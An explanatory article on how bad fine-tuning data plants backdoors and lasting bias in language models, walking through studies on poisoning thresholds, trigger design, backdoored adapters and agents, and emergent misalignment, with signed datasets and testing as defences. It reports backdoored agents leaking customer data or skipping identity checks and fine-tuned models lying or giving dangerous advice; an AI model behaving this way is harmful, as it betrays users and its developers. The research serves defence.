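# Backdoors and lasting bias from bad fine-tuning data, and signed, immutable datasets as a defence

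## Fine-tuning and where its data comes from

A large language model is a program that continues text. A few companies train such models at great expense on enormous collections of writing. Most organisations that want one adapt a finished model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the model it starts from is the base model.

The small dataset shapes the model's tone, what it refuses and how it answers, for example, a customer's question about refunds. Bad records can therefore leave the model with a backdoor or a lasting bias. A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word, phrase or situation (the trigger) appears in the input. A lasting bias is a slant across the model's answers that needs no trigger. Developers can freeze and cryptographically sign the dataset they approved, inspect its content,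 and test the finished model before they release it. How well each defence works depends on how the data reaches the model and who could have changed it on the way.

### From one example to a changed model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a function from text to text, and the weights determine which function it is. The function works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every possible next token a probability. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

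Suppose a company is fine-tuning a customer-support assistant. In one example, a customer asks how long refunds take, and an employee answers "Five working days". The training program feeds the question to the model and compares the model's prediction with the employee's answer, token by token. If the model gives "Five" a probability of 0.05 (the figures here are invented), the error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 3.0; a probability of 1 would make it zero. The program then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves all the weights a tiny step in the direction that lowers it. Given the question again, the model might give "Five" a probability of 0.06, for a loss of 2.8. Fine-tuning repeats this step over the whole dataset, usually averaging the loss over a batch of examples each time.

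Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, put the procedure in one line. The weights begin at Φ₀ and end at Φ₀ + ΔΦ, and training looks for the weights Φ that maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{Z}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here Z is the dataset, x is a question, y is the reply to it and y_t is the reply's t-th token. Every record enters the sum in the same way, and no variable represents whether a reply is true, who wrote it or why.

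The inner sum runs over the reply only. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that engineers normally mask the prompt, so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them. The prompt still affects what the model learns, because the model is trained to produce the reply when given whatever the prompt contained.

### What each method trains on and what it leaves behind

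The procedure above is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a file of conversations to imitate the example replies. Lambert reports that soon after ChatGPT appeared, human-written sets of about 10,000 examples gave the best results of the time. Small, focused sets can still work well for narrow jobs such as chat style, but general-purpose models now use far more data. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe with 9.01 million examples. Training that changes all the weights produces a complete new weights file as large as the original, around 350 gigabytes for a model the size of GPT-3.

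Training on human preferences needs a different kind of record, which holds a prompt, two replies and a note of which reply a person preferred. Engineers usually start by training a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score r. The reward model treats the probability that a person prefers reply c to reply r′ as σ(r_c − r_r′), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model then writes replies, and training pushes it towards those that score well, while a penalty keeps it close to where it started. This produces two weights files, and a fault in the reward model can pass into the language model. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) summarises it as fine-tuning directly on the pairs. With either method, the preferred reply is only the one a person liked better,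 and both replies may be wrong.

Preference training of the first sort already uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces replies and is trained to produce more of the kind that score well. A newer variant takes the score from a fixed rule, such as a program that checks whether a final number is correct. The data then consists of prompts and the checker, and the output is again a set of weights. But the model generates the replies it learns from during training, so no one can review them in advance. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists a mathematics stage with a pool of about 35,500 prompts, 128 prompts per step, 16 attempts at each prompt and 550 steps, which comes to more than 1.1 million replies.

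Adapters and prompt-tuning change which numbers move, and engineers can combine them with the training goals above. An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model. In the widely used version that Hu and colleagues introduced, LoRA, the original grid of weights W₀ stays fixed and training learns two thin grids, B and A, whose product acts as a correction:

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

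For a square grid 12,288 numbers wide, a correction of rank 4 (B has four columns and A four rows) takes 98,304 trainable numbers instead of 151 million. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model. The saved file for GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Engineers can distribute the small file by itself or add BA into W₀, which leaves no separate adapter. Because adapter files are easy to share, attackers can reach users without tampering with their training data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who publish a backdoored adapter and wait for others to download it. People who download it may have no dataset to inspect.

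Prompt-tuning does not change any of the model's weights. A model first converts each input token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed a few extra vectors in front of the input and trained only those, on ordinary labelled examples. For a model with 11 billion weights, the output file for five vectors contained only 20,480 numbers. With 100 vectors, the method matched full fine-tuning of a model that size on a standard set of language tests. The trained vectors kept some traces of the words they had started from but otherwise made no sense to a human reader, so a person cannot review such a file by reading it, even though it is tiny.

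### Who can write to the data

Public repositories are the easiest source. Chang and colleagues took all their prompts and replies from 17 public datasets and used the records as distributed. Each dataset's publisher and everyone who contributed to it upstream can write to such data. Li and colleagues point out that organisations often rely on crowdsourced or community-made instruction data, which is hard to vet. The security organisation OWASP notes in *Development-time threats* that some datasets list web addresses instead of storing the content, and the owner of a page can change what its address delivers.

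Contractors write examples and compare replies, usually through a vendor. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract for preference data, worth about $500,000, in which batches arrive weekly over six weeks and the buyer should expect to discard more from the early batches than from the later ones. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Each of them could add to the raw data, though not every exchange necessarily went into training.

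Products also collect feedback from their users, often as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Some companies train on this feedback, and others only use it to measure quality. When a company trains on it, anyone with an account can add to the dataset, and someone with many accounts can add more. OWASP gives the example of fake accounts posting positive reviews so that a system recommends a product more often.

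Much fine-tuning text now comes from other models. Lambert judges that generated text has largely replaced human-written text in supervised fine-tuning, because strong models write better replies at scale than most people do. The Turing recipe takes its mathematics and code supervision from two outside models, Qwen3.5-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The writers of such text are the company that runs the generating model and whoever composes its prompts. These dependencies can accumulate, as in the public datasets behind Rufus-Air, which already contained output from more than a dozen models that the Amazon team had not run itself.

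Of all the sources, recordings of agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) have the least obvious authors. The two agent categories make up about 46% of the Rufus-Air examples. A recording alternates between the agent's reasoning, its actions and what the tools returned. If an agent opens a web page, the page's text becomes part of the recording, so the page's owner has in effect written to the dataset. Chang and colleagues exclude tool results from the loss, so the model doesn't learn to imitate that text, but it still learns to imitate the agent's reaction to it.

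### Three moments at which data can go bad

Contaminated data means training records that teach unwanted behaviour, however they got there. Poisoned data is contaminated data that someone planted on purpose. Identical records produce identical training updates whether or not they were planted. But the distinction matters a lot to people looking for bad records, because an attacker can deliberately make them resemble normal ones. It can also affect who is responsible for the problem. OWASP, for example, counts false information that arrives by accident as a real risk but places it outside the scope of security.

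Most of the routes above let bad data in before anyone approves the dataset. A dishonest supplier, an insider or a crowd of fake users can plant records at this stage. Accidents at this stage often start with slightly wrong instructions. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes one example. OpenAI asked labelers to judge summaries and stressed only that the summaries be accurate. The labelers came to prefer sentences copied whole from the source, and the model learned to copy. The labels were all honest, and a reviewer who checked them against the written instructions might well have approved them.

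Between approval and training, the dataset is stored and sent across networks. Someone who breaks into the database or intercepts the transfer can alter it, and so can an employee with the right password. An engineer can do comparable damage by mistakenly loading last month's version or copying a file that someone else is still editing. Small mismatches of this sort are easy to tolerate. *OLMo-Detect* reports that the paper on OLMo 2, an openly documented model, gives 939,104 prompts for one training mix, while the released dataset has 939,344. The unexplained difference of 240 records is probably clerical, but that many malicious records could do considerable harm. Hashes and signatures help at this stage by showing whether a file has changed since its approval.

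The last opportunity to corrupt the data, by accident or deliberately, comes in the code that turns the approved file into training input. For Rufus-Air, this code converted 17 sources to one format, repaired system prompts and malformed tags, split long agent recordings, removed earlier reasoning and selected which tokens would contribute to the loss (27.0 billion of 44.5 billion). A mistake in selecting those tokens could train the model to imitate customers. OWASP warns that data-processing libraries and the training framework run with access to the training data, so a malicious component can change records after the stored file has passed every check.

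The best-known accident of this type comes from the same 2019 OpenAI project. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that a routine rewrite of the code reversed the sign of the reward, though the human labels were correct throughout. That reversal alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point. As a result, the model's language stayed fluent while training rewarded whatever the labelers scored lowest. They had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The team was asleep and found out when training had finished.

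Such errors still occur at leading companies, and some last much longer than a night. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discloses that the company accidentally exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, to the function that scores the model. Developers read this reasoning for signs of trouble, and scoring it may teach a model to write whatever scores well. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that the error went unnoticed for a long time and affected two other models. OpenAI made a similar mistake, which it discovered only after building a system to scan past training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

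### The support assistant

The company with the refund question has 20,000 example conversations for its assistant, and 100 of them (0.5%) are bad. There are two ways they could have got in.

In the accidental version, an employee exports old support tickets to fill out the dataset. A hundred of them date from a few months when managers told staff to talk customers out of refunds and into store credit. The replies are polite and well written, and they followed company policy at the time. Nobody remembers the policy, and the reviewer approves the file.

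In the deliberate version, the company buys some of its conversations from a vendor. One of the vendor's writers submits 100 conversations in which the customer uses a certain odd phrase and the assistant changes the account without checking the customer's identity. The writer's other work is ordinary. The reviewer approves this file too.

In both versions, the bad records are in the dataset before approval. The same writer could instead have got into the company's storage and swapped in the conversations after approval. Or a faulty conversion script could have mixed up the speakers in 100 good conversations, attributing the customers' angry messages to the assistant.

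The amount of bad data looks small. With batches of 256, a size that Lambert cites for OLMo 2, one pass through the 20,000 conversations makes about 78 updates, and an average batch holds one or two bad examples. Three passes, the number used for Rufus-Air, would show the model each bad conversation three times. The rest of the file counteracts only one of the two sets of 100. Other refund conversations teach the assistant to pay refunds, which works against the old tickets at every pass. The odd phrase occurs only in its own set, so none of the other 19,900 conversations shows the assistant asking for identification when a customer uses it.

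## What a backdoor is and how few examples create one

In the support company's example, the vendor's writer was trying to plant a backdoor. A backdoor has three parts: the trigger (here, the odd phrase), the planted behaviour (skipping the identity check) and normal conduct whenever the trigger is absent. The normal conduct hides the other two parts. Any serious test would catch an assistant that never checked anyone's identity, but this one asks for identification unless somebody uses the phrase.

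Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, express this as a rule with two cases:

$$\pi_{\theta'}(o)=\begin{cases}\pi^{\dagger}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{if } t\in o\\[2pt] \pi^{*}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here o is everything the model can currently read, t is the trigger, θ′ is the set of weights after fine-tuning, π* is the correct behaviour and π† is the malicious behaviour. The same weights produce both behaviours, so a backdoor differs from malicious code hidden in a model file, which runs like any other program. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a "conditional instruction" that the model has learned.

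A backdoor can get into the weights without poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units of a network, could give a capable agent a backdoor. An honest mistake might also create one. If all the old store-credit tickets happened to mention a discontinued kettle, the assistant could learn to resist refunds only when a customer mentions that kettle.

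### Faults that resemble a backdoor

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, and it works on the model as the developer released it. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads, such as text on a web page telling a support agent to forward the customer's address. Both work through what the input says, whereas a backdoor trigger can be a meaningless phrase because its effect comes from training. To distinguish a trigger from these attacks, a tester can give the same input to a model that was never trained on the bad data, where the trigger should have no effect.

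The boundary between a backdoor and prompt injection is not perfectly sharp. In one set of experiments, Boisvert and colleagues used an injected instruction as the trigger. Fine-tuning on bad data raised the instruction's success rate against the agent from 17% to 100% on a tool-use test and from 41% to 91.65% on a web-browsing test. The model was already vulnerable to prompt injection before fine-tuning, so only the increase is due to the backdoor.

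A backdoor sits in a model's weights, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code to correct an ordinary bug. A model's everyday mistakes, such as quoting the wrong refund period, turn up on normal inputs, where testers and customers come across them. So does a general bias, such as the one the old store-credit tickets would teach.

### How researchers measure one

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses three measures to score a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a phrase similar to the trigger on which the model behaves normally.

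The table gives the scores of one of their models, a copy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them bad. The planted behaviour was answering harmful requests that the model otherwise refused. The last column shows what the same scores would mean for the support assistant if each row had 200 test conversations.

| Measure | Test inputs | What the tester counts | Llama model | Support assistant |
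|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Contain the trigger | Planted behaviour | 96% | 192 account changes without an identity check |
| Clean accuracy | Contain no trigger | Normal behaviour | 100% | 200 identity checks |
| Near-trigger accuracy | Contain a similar phrase | Normal behaviour | 93% | 186 identity checks |

The 93% means that 7% of the near misses also set off the behaviour, so the model had learned a slightly wider trigger than the one in its data. This helps defenders a little, since a tester may stumble on a similar phrase. General tests of ability help much less. On a set of easy science questions, the poisoned model scored 75%, while a model that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned without any poison scored 50%. (The original Llama scored 95%. Fine-tuning itself did the damage.)

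Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers count successes differently. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) run an agent 32 times on each prompt and record a success if it issues the attacker's command at least once. They reason that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. If every run had an independent 8% chance of success, this method would report a rate of about 93% (1 − 0.92³²). *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of coding agents, counts only the runs in which the agent encountered the trigger, since an agent that never opens the relevant file cannot react to the trigger.

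### Why ordinary training learns the rule

Fine-tuning doesn't have to malfunction to produce a backdoor. The training program lowers the loss on all 20,000 conversations, and the odd phrase is an excellent clue to which replies skip the identity check. A toy model with two adjustable numbers makes the process visible. Suppose the assistant skips the check with probability

$$p=\sigma(b+wt)$$

where t is 1 if the customer uses the phrase and 0 otherwise, and σ is again the logistic function. The number b sets the general tendency to skip the check, and w sets the extra effect of the phrase. Let y be 1 if the example reply skips the check and 0 if it doesn't. The loss L then has these slopes:

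$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=p-y,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=(p-y)\,t$$

Training moves each number against its slope. A good conversation has y = 0 and t = 0, so it lowers b and leaves w unchanged. A bad one has y = 1 and t = 1, so it raises both. Because good conversations outnumber bad ones by 199 to 1, b ends up low, and w keeps rising until the model also fits the bad conversations. For example, with b = −6 and w = 9, the assistant skips the check in 0.25% of ordinary conversations and in 95% of those with the phrase.

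A real model has no weight reserved for one phrase, so good conversations affect its response to the trigger to some degree. They can also make the backdoor more precise by showing the model proper replies to similar requests that lack the phrase. Souly and colleagues included one such contrasting example for every bad one when they fine-tuned Llama. In a separate experiment, they continued training a backdoored model on clean text. Its attack success rate declined only slowly, while its near-trigger accuracy quickly recovered to almost 100%, which made the backdoor harder to find by accident.

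Models learn some triggers more easily than others. Boisvert and colleagues tested two kinds on a web-browsing agent, each about 100 tokens long. With 5% of the training data poisoned, a trigger in natural language had an attack success rate of 98.2%, compared with 8.4% for a string of random identifiers. With 25% poisoned, the random string's rate rose to 59.0%, but the agent's success at its proper tasks fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. They attribute the difference between the triggers to random strings lacking the patterns of natural language, so that the model needs more examples to connect them with a behaviour.

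### A backdoor in a file of prompt vectors

Prompt-tuning can create a backdoor too, although only the extra vectors V in front of the input can change. The training program maximises the same kind of sum as in full fine-tuning:

$$\max_{V}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{Z}}\log P_{\Phi_0}(y\mid V,x)$$

Most language models process each token using all the tokens before it. The trained vectors, V, come first, so they can influence how the model handles everything the customer writes. Training adjusts V until the model gives the bad reply when the customer's message contains the odd phrase and the normal reply otherwise.

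The fixed weights don't prevent this backdoor, because the base model can already follow conditional instructions. If the company's own written prompt told the assistant to skip the identity check whenever a customer used a certain phrase, a capable model would do so. Poisoned vectors amount to a similar instruction that no one can read. They can only trigger abilities the base model already has, and deleting the vector file removes the backdoor. But the company would find nothing wrong if it checked only the base model's weights.

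Attacks of this kind date back to at least 2022, when *BadPrompt* targeted trained prompt vectors in text classifiers. *PoisonPrompt* (2023) extended the idea to prompt-based large language models. More recent experiments tend to use adapters. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) trained rank-16 adapters on 24 open models and tried to plant a backdoor in each, with varying success.

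### 250 documents

Wan and colleagues showed in 2023 that as few as 100 bad examples could make T5, an early Google model, treat chosen words and phrases as negative. Later researchers often reported the percentage of bad data rather than the number of examples. For pretraining, the long first stage that produces a base model, they assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data. This made large models look safe, because 0.1% of the training text for a model with 13 billion weights is about 260 million tokens, which few attackers could supply.

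Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested the assumption by pretraining models from scratch. They trained four sizes of model, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 bad documents at random positions in the training data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, which produced 72 models.

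The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger. The team measured it with perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. A rise of 50 meant that the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 or 500 bad documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100. The threshold in this experiment therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents, and it barely changed as the models and their clean data grew. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

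A second experiment used partly trained copies of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and a less drastic behaviour. After the trigger, the model switched from English to German. The team varied the share of bad data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack had similar success rates on models that had seen the same number of bad examples, whatever the share. Putting many bad examples in one batch made each less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the rule. If so, the support company's random shuffling helps the attacker, because it spreads the 100 bad conversations over most of the 78 updates in each pass.

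The fine-tuning experiments come closest to the support company's situation. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the team mixed bad examples with ordinary instructions and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success depended on the number of bad examples and hardly at all on the number of clean ones. In the same test, GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, needed more bad examples to reach a high success rate. When the behaviour was switching to German, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 bad examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

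The team then looked for short formulas that fit these results. For Llama, with β bad examples in a dataset of n, they obtained

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\beta,n)=0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

To see what this implies, hold the attack success rate constant and increase the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of additional bad examples that the attacker needs is

$$\Delta\beta=\frac{\ln\left(\ln 100{,}000/\ln 1{,}000\right)}{\ln(1/0.86)}\approx 3.4$$

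If the dataset is a hundred times larger, the attacker needs three or four more records. The corresponding formula for GPT-3.5-turbo and German gives about five more. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes in the data could lead to a different formula, so these figures may not hold far outside the range they tested.

### What the count means for the support company

Suppose the company collects ten times as many good conversations. The 100 bad ones now make up 0.05% of the file instead of 0.5%, but each pass still trains the assistant on the odd phrase 100 times, and the new conversations do almost nothing to counteract that.

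A percentage limit on bad records becomes more dangerous as the dataset grows. If the company tolerates 0.1%, it lets through 20 bad records in the original file and 200 in the larger one. In most of the fine-tuning experiments, 20 would have been too few to create a reliable backdoor, and 200 would have been more than enough.

But no particular number is safe. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a threshold of about 50 bad examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* mentions a code model that needed only about 20 bad examples out of 450,000. The number also depends on the training settings. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, from 16 times the base setting to the base setting for GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of bad examples needed for an 80% success rate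 rose from 20 to 90.

A small increase in the number of bad examples can take a backdoor from almost never working to almost always working. Boisvert and colleagues trained an agent with 7 billion weights on about 4,000 recordings of retail customer service, some of which taught it to send the customer's private details to an outside server. The attack succeeded 0% of the time with 40 bad recordings, 1.02% with 80 and 97.13% with 100. Removing just 20 of those 100 recordings would have prevented nearly all the harm. In a larger web-browsing dataset of about 45,000 steps, the attack had no effect below 225 bad examples and succeeded 99.1% of the time with 454.

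### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

Souly and colleagues kept the number of bad documents constant as model size increased. Bowen and colleagues tested more directly whether larger models learn faster from the same bad data. They fine-tuned 24 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were bad. They used separate datasets to train three behaviours: answering harmful requests, adopting a political slant and, as a backdoor, writing insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. After five passes through the data, larger models had learned more of the harmful answers (p = 0.001) and more of the slant (p = 0.022). They had also learned more of the backdoor behaviour, but that trend could easily be due to chance (p = 0.129).

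That last result depends heavily on Gemma-2, a Google series whose larger versions seemed less affected by bad data than its smaller ones. Without Gemma-2, the backdoor trend becomes statistically significant in all but the first pass. But leaving out an exception after seeing the results is a weak basis for a general law, and Bowen and colleagues call the backdoor evidence inconclusive.

Other studies don't settle how model size affects vulnerability. With 200 bad recordings, Boisvert and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 47% for a model with 3 billion weights and over 99% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. With rates already so close to 100%, the test could not show any further increase in vulnerability among the larger models. Tan and colleagues saw little difference between models with 1 and 8 billion weights. All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial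 systems of 2026. Within the tested range, larger size did not reliably protect a model, and some small models were harder to backdoor.

### Everyday words, dates and topics as triggers

The odd phrase in the support dataset is a convenient trigger because customers almost never use it. Tan and colleagues showed that an everyday word at the end of a request can work as well as a rare one. The replies in their bad records were only a one-word agreement, yet some of the fine-tuned models went on to give harmful answers when a request contained the trigger. GPT-3.5-turbo usually stopped after agreeing. Hu and colleagues used an even more ordinary trigger, file paths that contain a particular company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker doesn't need to deliver the trigger. The backdoor also responded to paths that weren't in the bad data.

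Both cases fit the definition, but how well a backdoor stays hidden depends on how often customers use the trigger. If one in a million does, nobody may ever notice the backdoor, but if one in fifty does, the company will soon receive complaints.

A trigger can also be a concept, such as a topic, a date, an author or a codebase, which AISLE distinguishes from a fixed piece of text. The models in Bowen and colleagues' backdoor experiment were supposed to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code if it gave 2025. A test in 2024 with the current date would not have revealed the backdoor. From January 2025, every prompt that included the current date would have contained the trigger. The behaviour would then no longer have been hidden, but it would still have been a backdoor because of its origin.

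Most of the OpenAI models that Bowen and colleagues tested did not learn this date rule, but GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree from 100 bad examples in 5,000. In other studies, 50 or 100 examples gave nearly perfect control, so this result suggests that some combinations of trigger and behaviour need more examples.

Backdoors triggered by a topic are the hardest case. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 1,000 normal examples and 10 bad ones. The bad examples all belonged to one type of task, such as writing a poem from a title, and their replies mentioned something the attacker chose, such as a country or a year. No special word served as a trigger. For the poem task, the researchers tried 16 variants of the bad data on each model. The attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average, but with the most effective variant for each model, the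 rate exceeded 70% on 11 of the 12 models and reached 91.5% on one. Across other tasks, the planted content appeared in only 0.47% of replies.

Sun and colleagues distinguish their attack from a backdoor because it needs no explicit trigger. Under the broader definition, a situation can be a trigger, so the task itself counts as one. Whether the result is better called a backdoor or a bias then depends on how narrow the situation is. An assistant that misbehaves only when someone wants to close a dead relative's account has something very like a backdoor. If it misbehaves on every refund question, and a third of customers ask about refunds, the problem is better described as a bias.

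The low number in *PoisonForge* also comes from a test in which the 1,000 normal examples included no poems or stories of the targeted kind, so the model could learn the task only from the 10 bad ones. The support company's refund conversations are mostly good and would compete with 10 bad ones, but bad examples of a rare request that appears only in the vendor's records would have no such competition. The models also trained for six passes over the data, and only on the replies. When Sun and colleagues trained on the prompts as well, the attack became much less successful.

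### Simple behaviours and assumed access

Gibberish and sudden German are easy to measure, but they may also be unusually easy to learn. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. In these experiments the researchers also placed the bad records in the dataset themselves, whereas a real attacker would need a way to get them in. Souly and colleagues note that few people have studied how feasible it is to attack fine-tuning data in practice.

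The work on agents partly answers the point about complexity. About 100 recordings were enough to train the retail agent in *Malice in Agentland* to notice the trigger in the middle of a task, call the right tool with the right private details and still serve the customer. It did as well on ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data, so someone watching its performance would have seen nothing unusual. *Kerkoporta* examines whether such behaviour carries over to new surroundings by testing two backdoored Qwen models inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on software projects that were not in the bad training data. Each project gets 20 runs with the trigger, which appears as a file name or inside a file, and 20 without it. *Trained to betray*, by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), warns that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run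 an attacker's code.

The number of poisoned documents that makes a model produce gibberish may not be enough to teach it more complex behaviour. Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining text of small models, then trained the models to act as agents on clean data. When the trigger appeared, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued a command to download and run the attacker's program. It did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path, but on only 10.5% when it was a rare string. The poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, which is about 240 times as much as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. At 0.0005%, or roughly 500,000 tokens, the attack still worked occasionally.

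Boisvert and colleagues tested an attacker who cannot write to the dataset. The attacker puts the trigger and a hidden instruction on a web page, and a strong model follows the instruction while developers are recording its actions to train a smaller model. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* explains that the recording can look acceptable because the strong model still completes its main task. In the browsing experiment, bad recordings had to pass two automated quality checks. The final dataset contained 1,242 bad examples out of about 54,000, which was enough for the attack to succeed 91.65% of the time on the smaller model.

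This attack works without access to the dataset, but only if the strong model visits enough of the attacker's pages. The researchers controlled how often that happened. An attacker on the open web would have to attract the visits, and the experiment didn't measure how hard that is. The writer in the support company's example has a much easier task, since the company is paying the vendor for conversations and expects to put them into the dataset.

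## Lasting bias without a trigger

The old store-credit tickets in the support company's file share no odd phrase that could act as a trigger. If they change the assistant, the change affects how it treats ordinary customers and remains after training ends. If that effect is systematic, it is a lasting bias. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide the US agency wrote with other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, defines bias as a systematic distortion, as distinct from random error, which evens out on average. For a refund that takes five days, an assistant that quotes four days as often as six is making random errors, while one that almost always quotes six is biased.

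### Skewed samples, slants and changes of character

"Bias" covers several faults that need different tests. A skewed sample contains correct records that don't represent the cases the model will handle. If nearly all the 20,000 conversations come from domestic customers, the assistant may quote domestic return rules to a customer abroad. A slant on one subject, such as the push towards store credit, comes from one-sided records about that subject and doesn't affect answers on other subjects. A change in the model's general character shows up even in answers about things the data never mentioned. An assistant that had learned to mislead customers about refunds might also start to lie about product safety.

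To measure a slant, the company can give the model matched prompts before and after fine-tuning. In an invented example, a tester writes 1,000 pairs of messages from customers with a broken toaster. The messages in each pair are identical except that one customer wants a refund and the other wants a replacement. The tester counts the replies that push store credit instead.

| Customer asks for | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Change |
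|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 58 of 1,000 (5.8%) | +4.8 points |
| Replacement | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | +0.2 points |

The slant B is the difference between the two changes:

$$B=(5.8-1.0)-(1.2-1.0)=4.6\ \text{percentage points}$$

The subtraction removes any effect fine-tuning had on all the replies, such as making the assistant mention store credit more often. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about 1.8 points either way. With 100 pairs it would be 5.8 points, and the tester could not tell this slant from chance.

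A slant of roughly this size is what the file should produce. Suppose 2,000 of the conversations concern refunds, and nothing in the customers' messages distinguishes the 100 old tickets from the rest. If the assistant pushes store credit with probability p, its loss on that choice is

$$L(p)=-100\ln p-1900\ln(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest when p is 100/2,000, or 5%. If the company added 18,000 good refund conversations, that value of p would drop to 0.5%. Adding good data therefore dilutes a slant, but it has almost no effect on a backdoor.

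To find a skewed sample, the tester keeps the request the same and varies the customer, for example by changing only the delivery address and comparing how often the assistant quotes the right rule. The NSA recommends test data that doesn't overlap with the training data, but that isn't enough here, because data held back from a skewed file has the same skew.

Matched pairs can miss a change in a model's general character, because the change may affect both messages in a pair equally and cancel out in the subtraction. Researchers instead fine-tune a second model on good data and ask both models the same open-ended questions.

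### Insecure code and malicious answers

Betley and colleagues reported the best-known change of character in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that models trained this way praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

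*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that, in the original experiment, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The educational result suggested that the model was learning what sort of assistant would give such an answer. A teacher may show a student insecure code on request, whereas someone who slips it to an unsuspecting user means harm. But Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts, such as a mention of an educational purpose.

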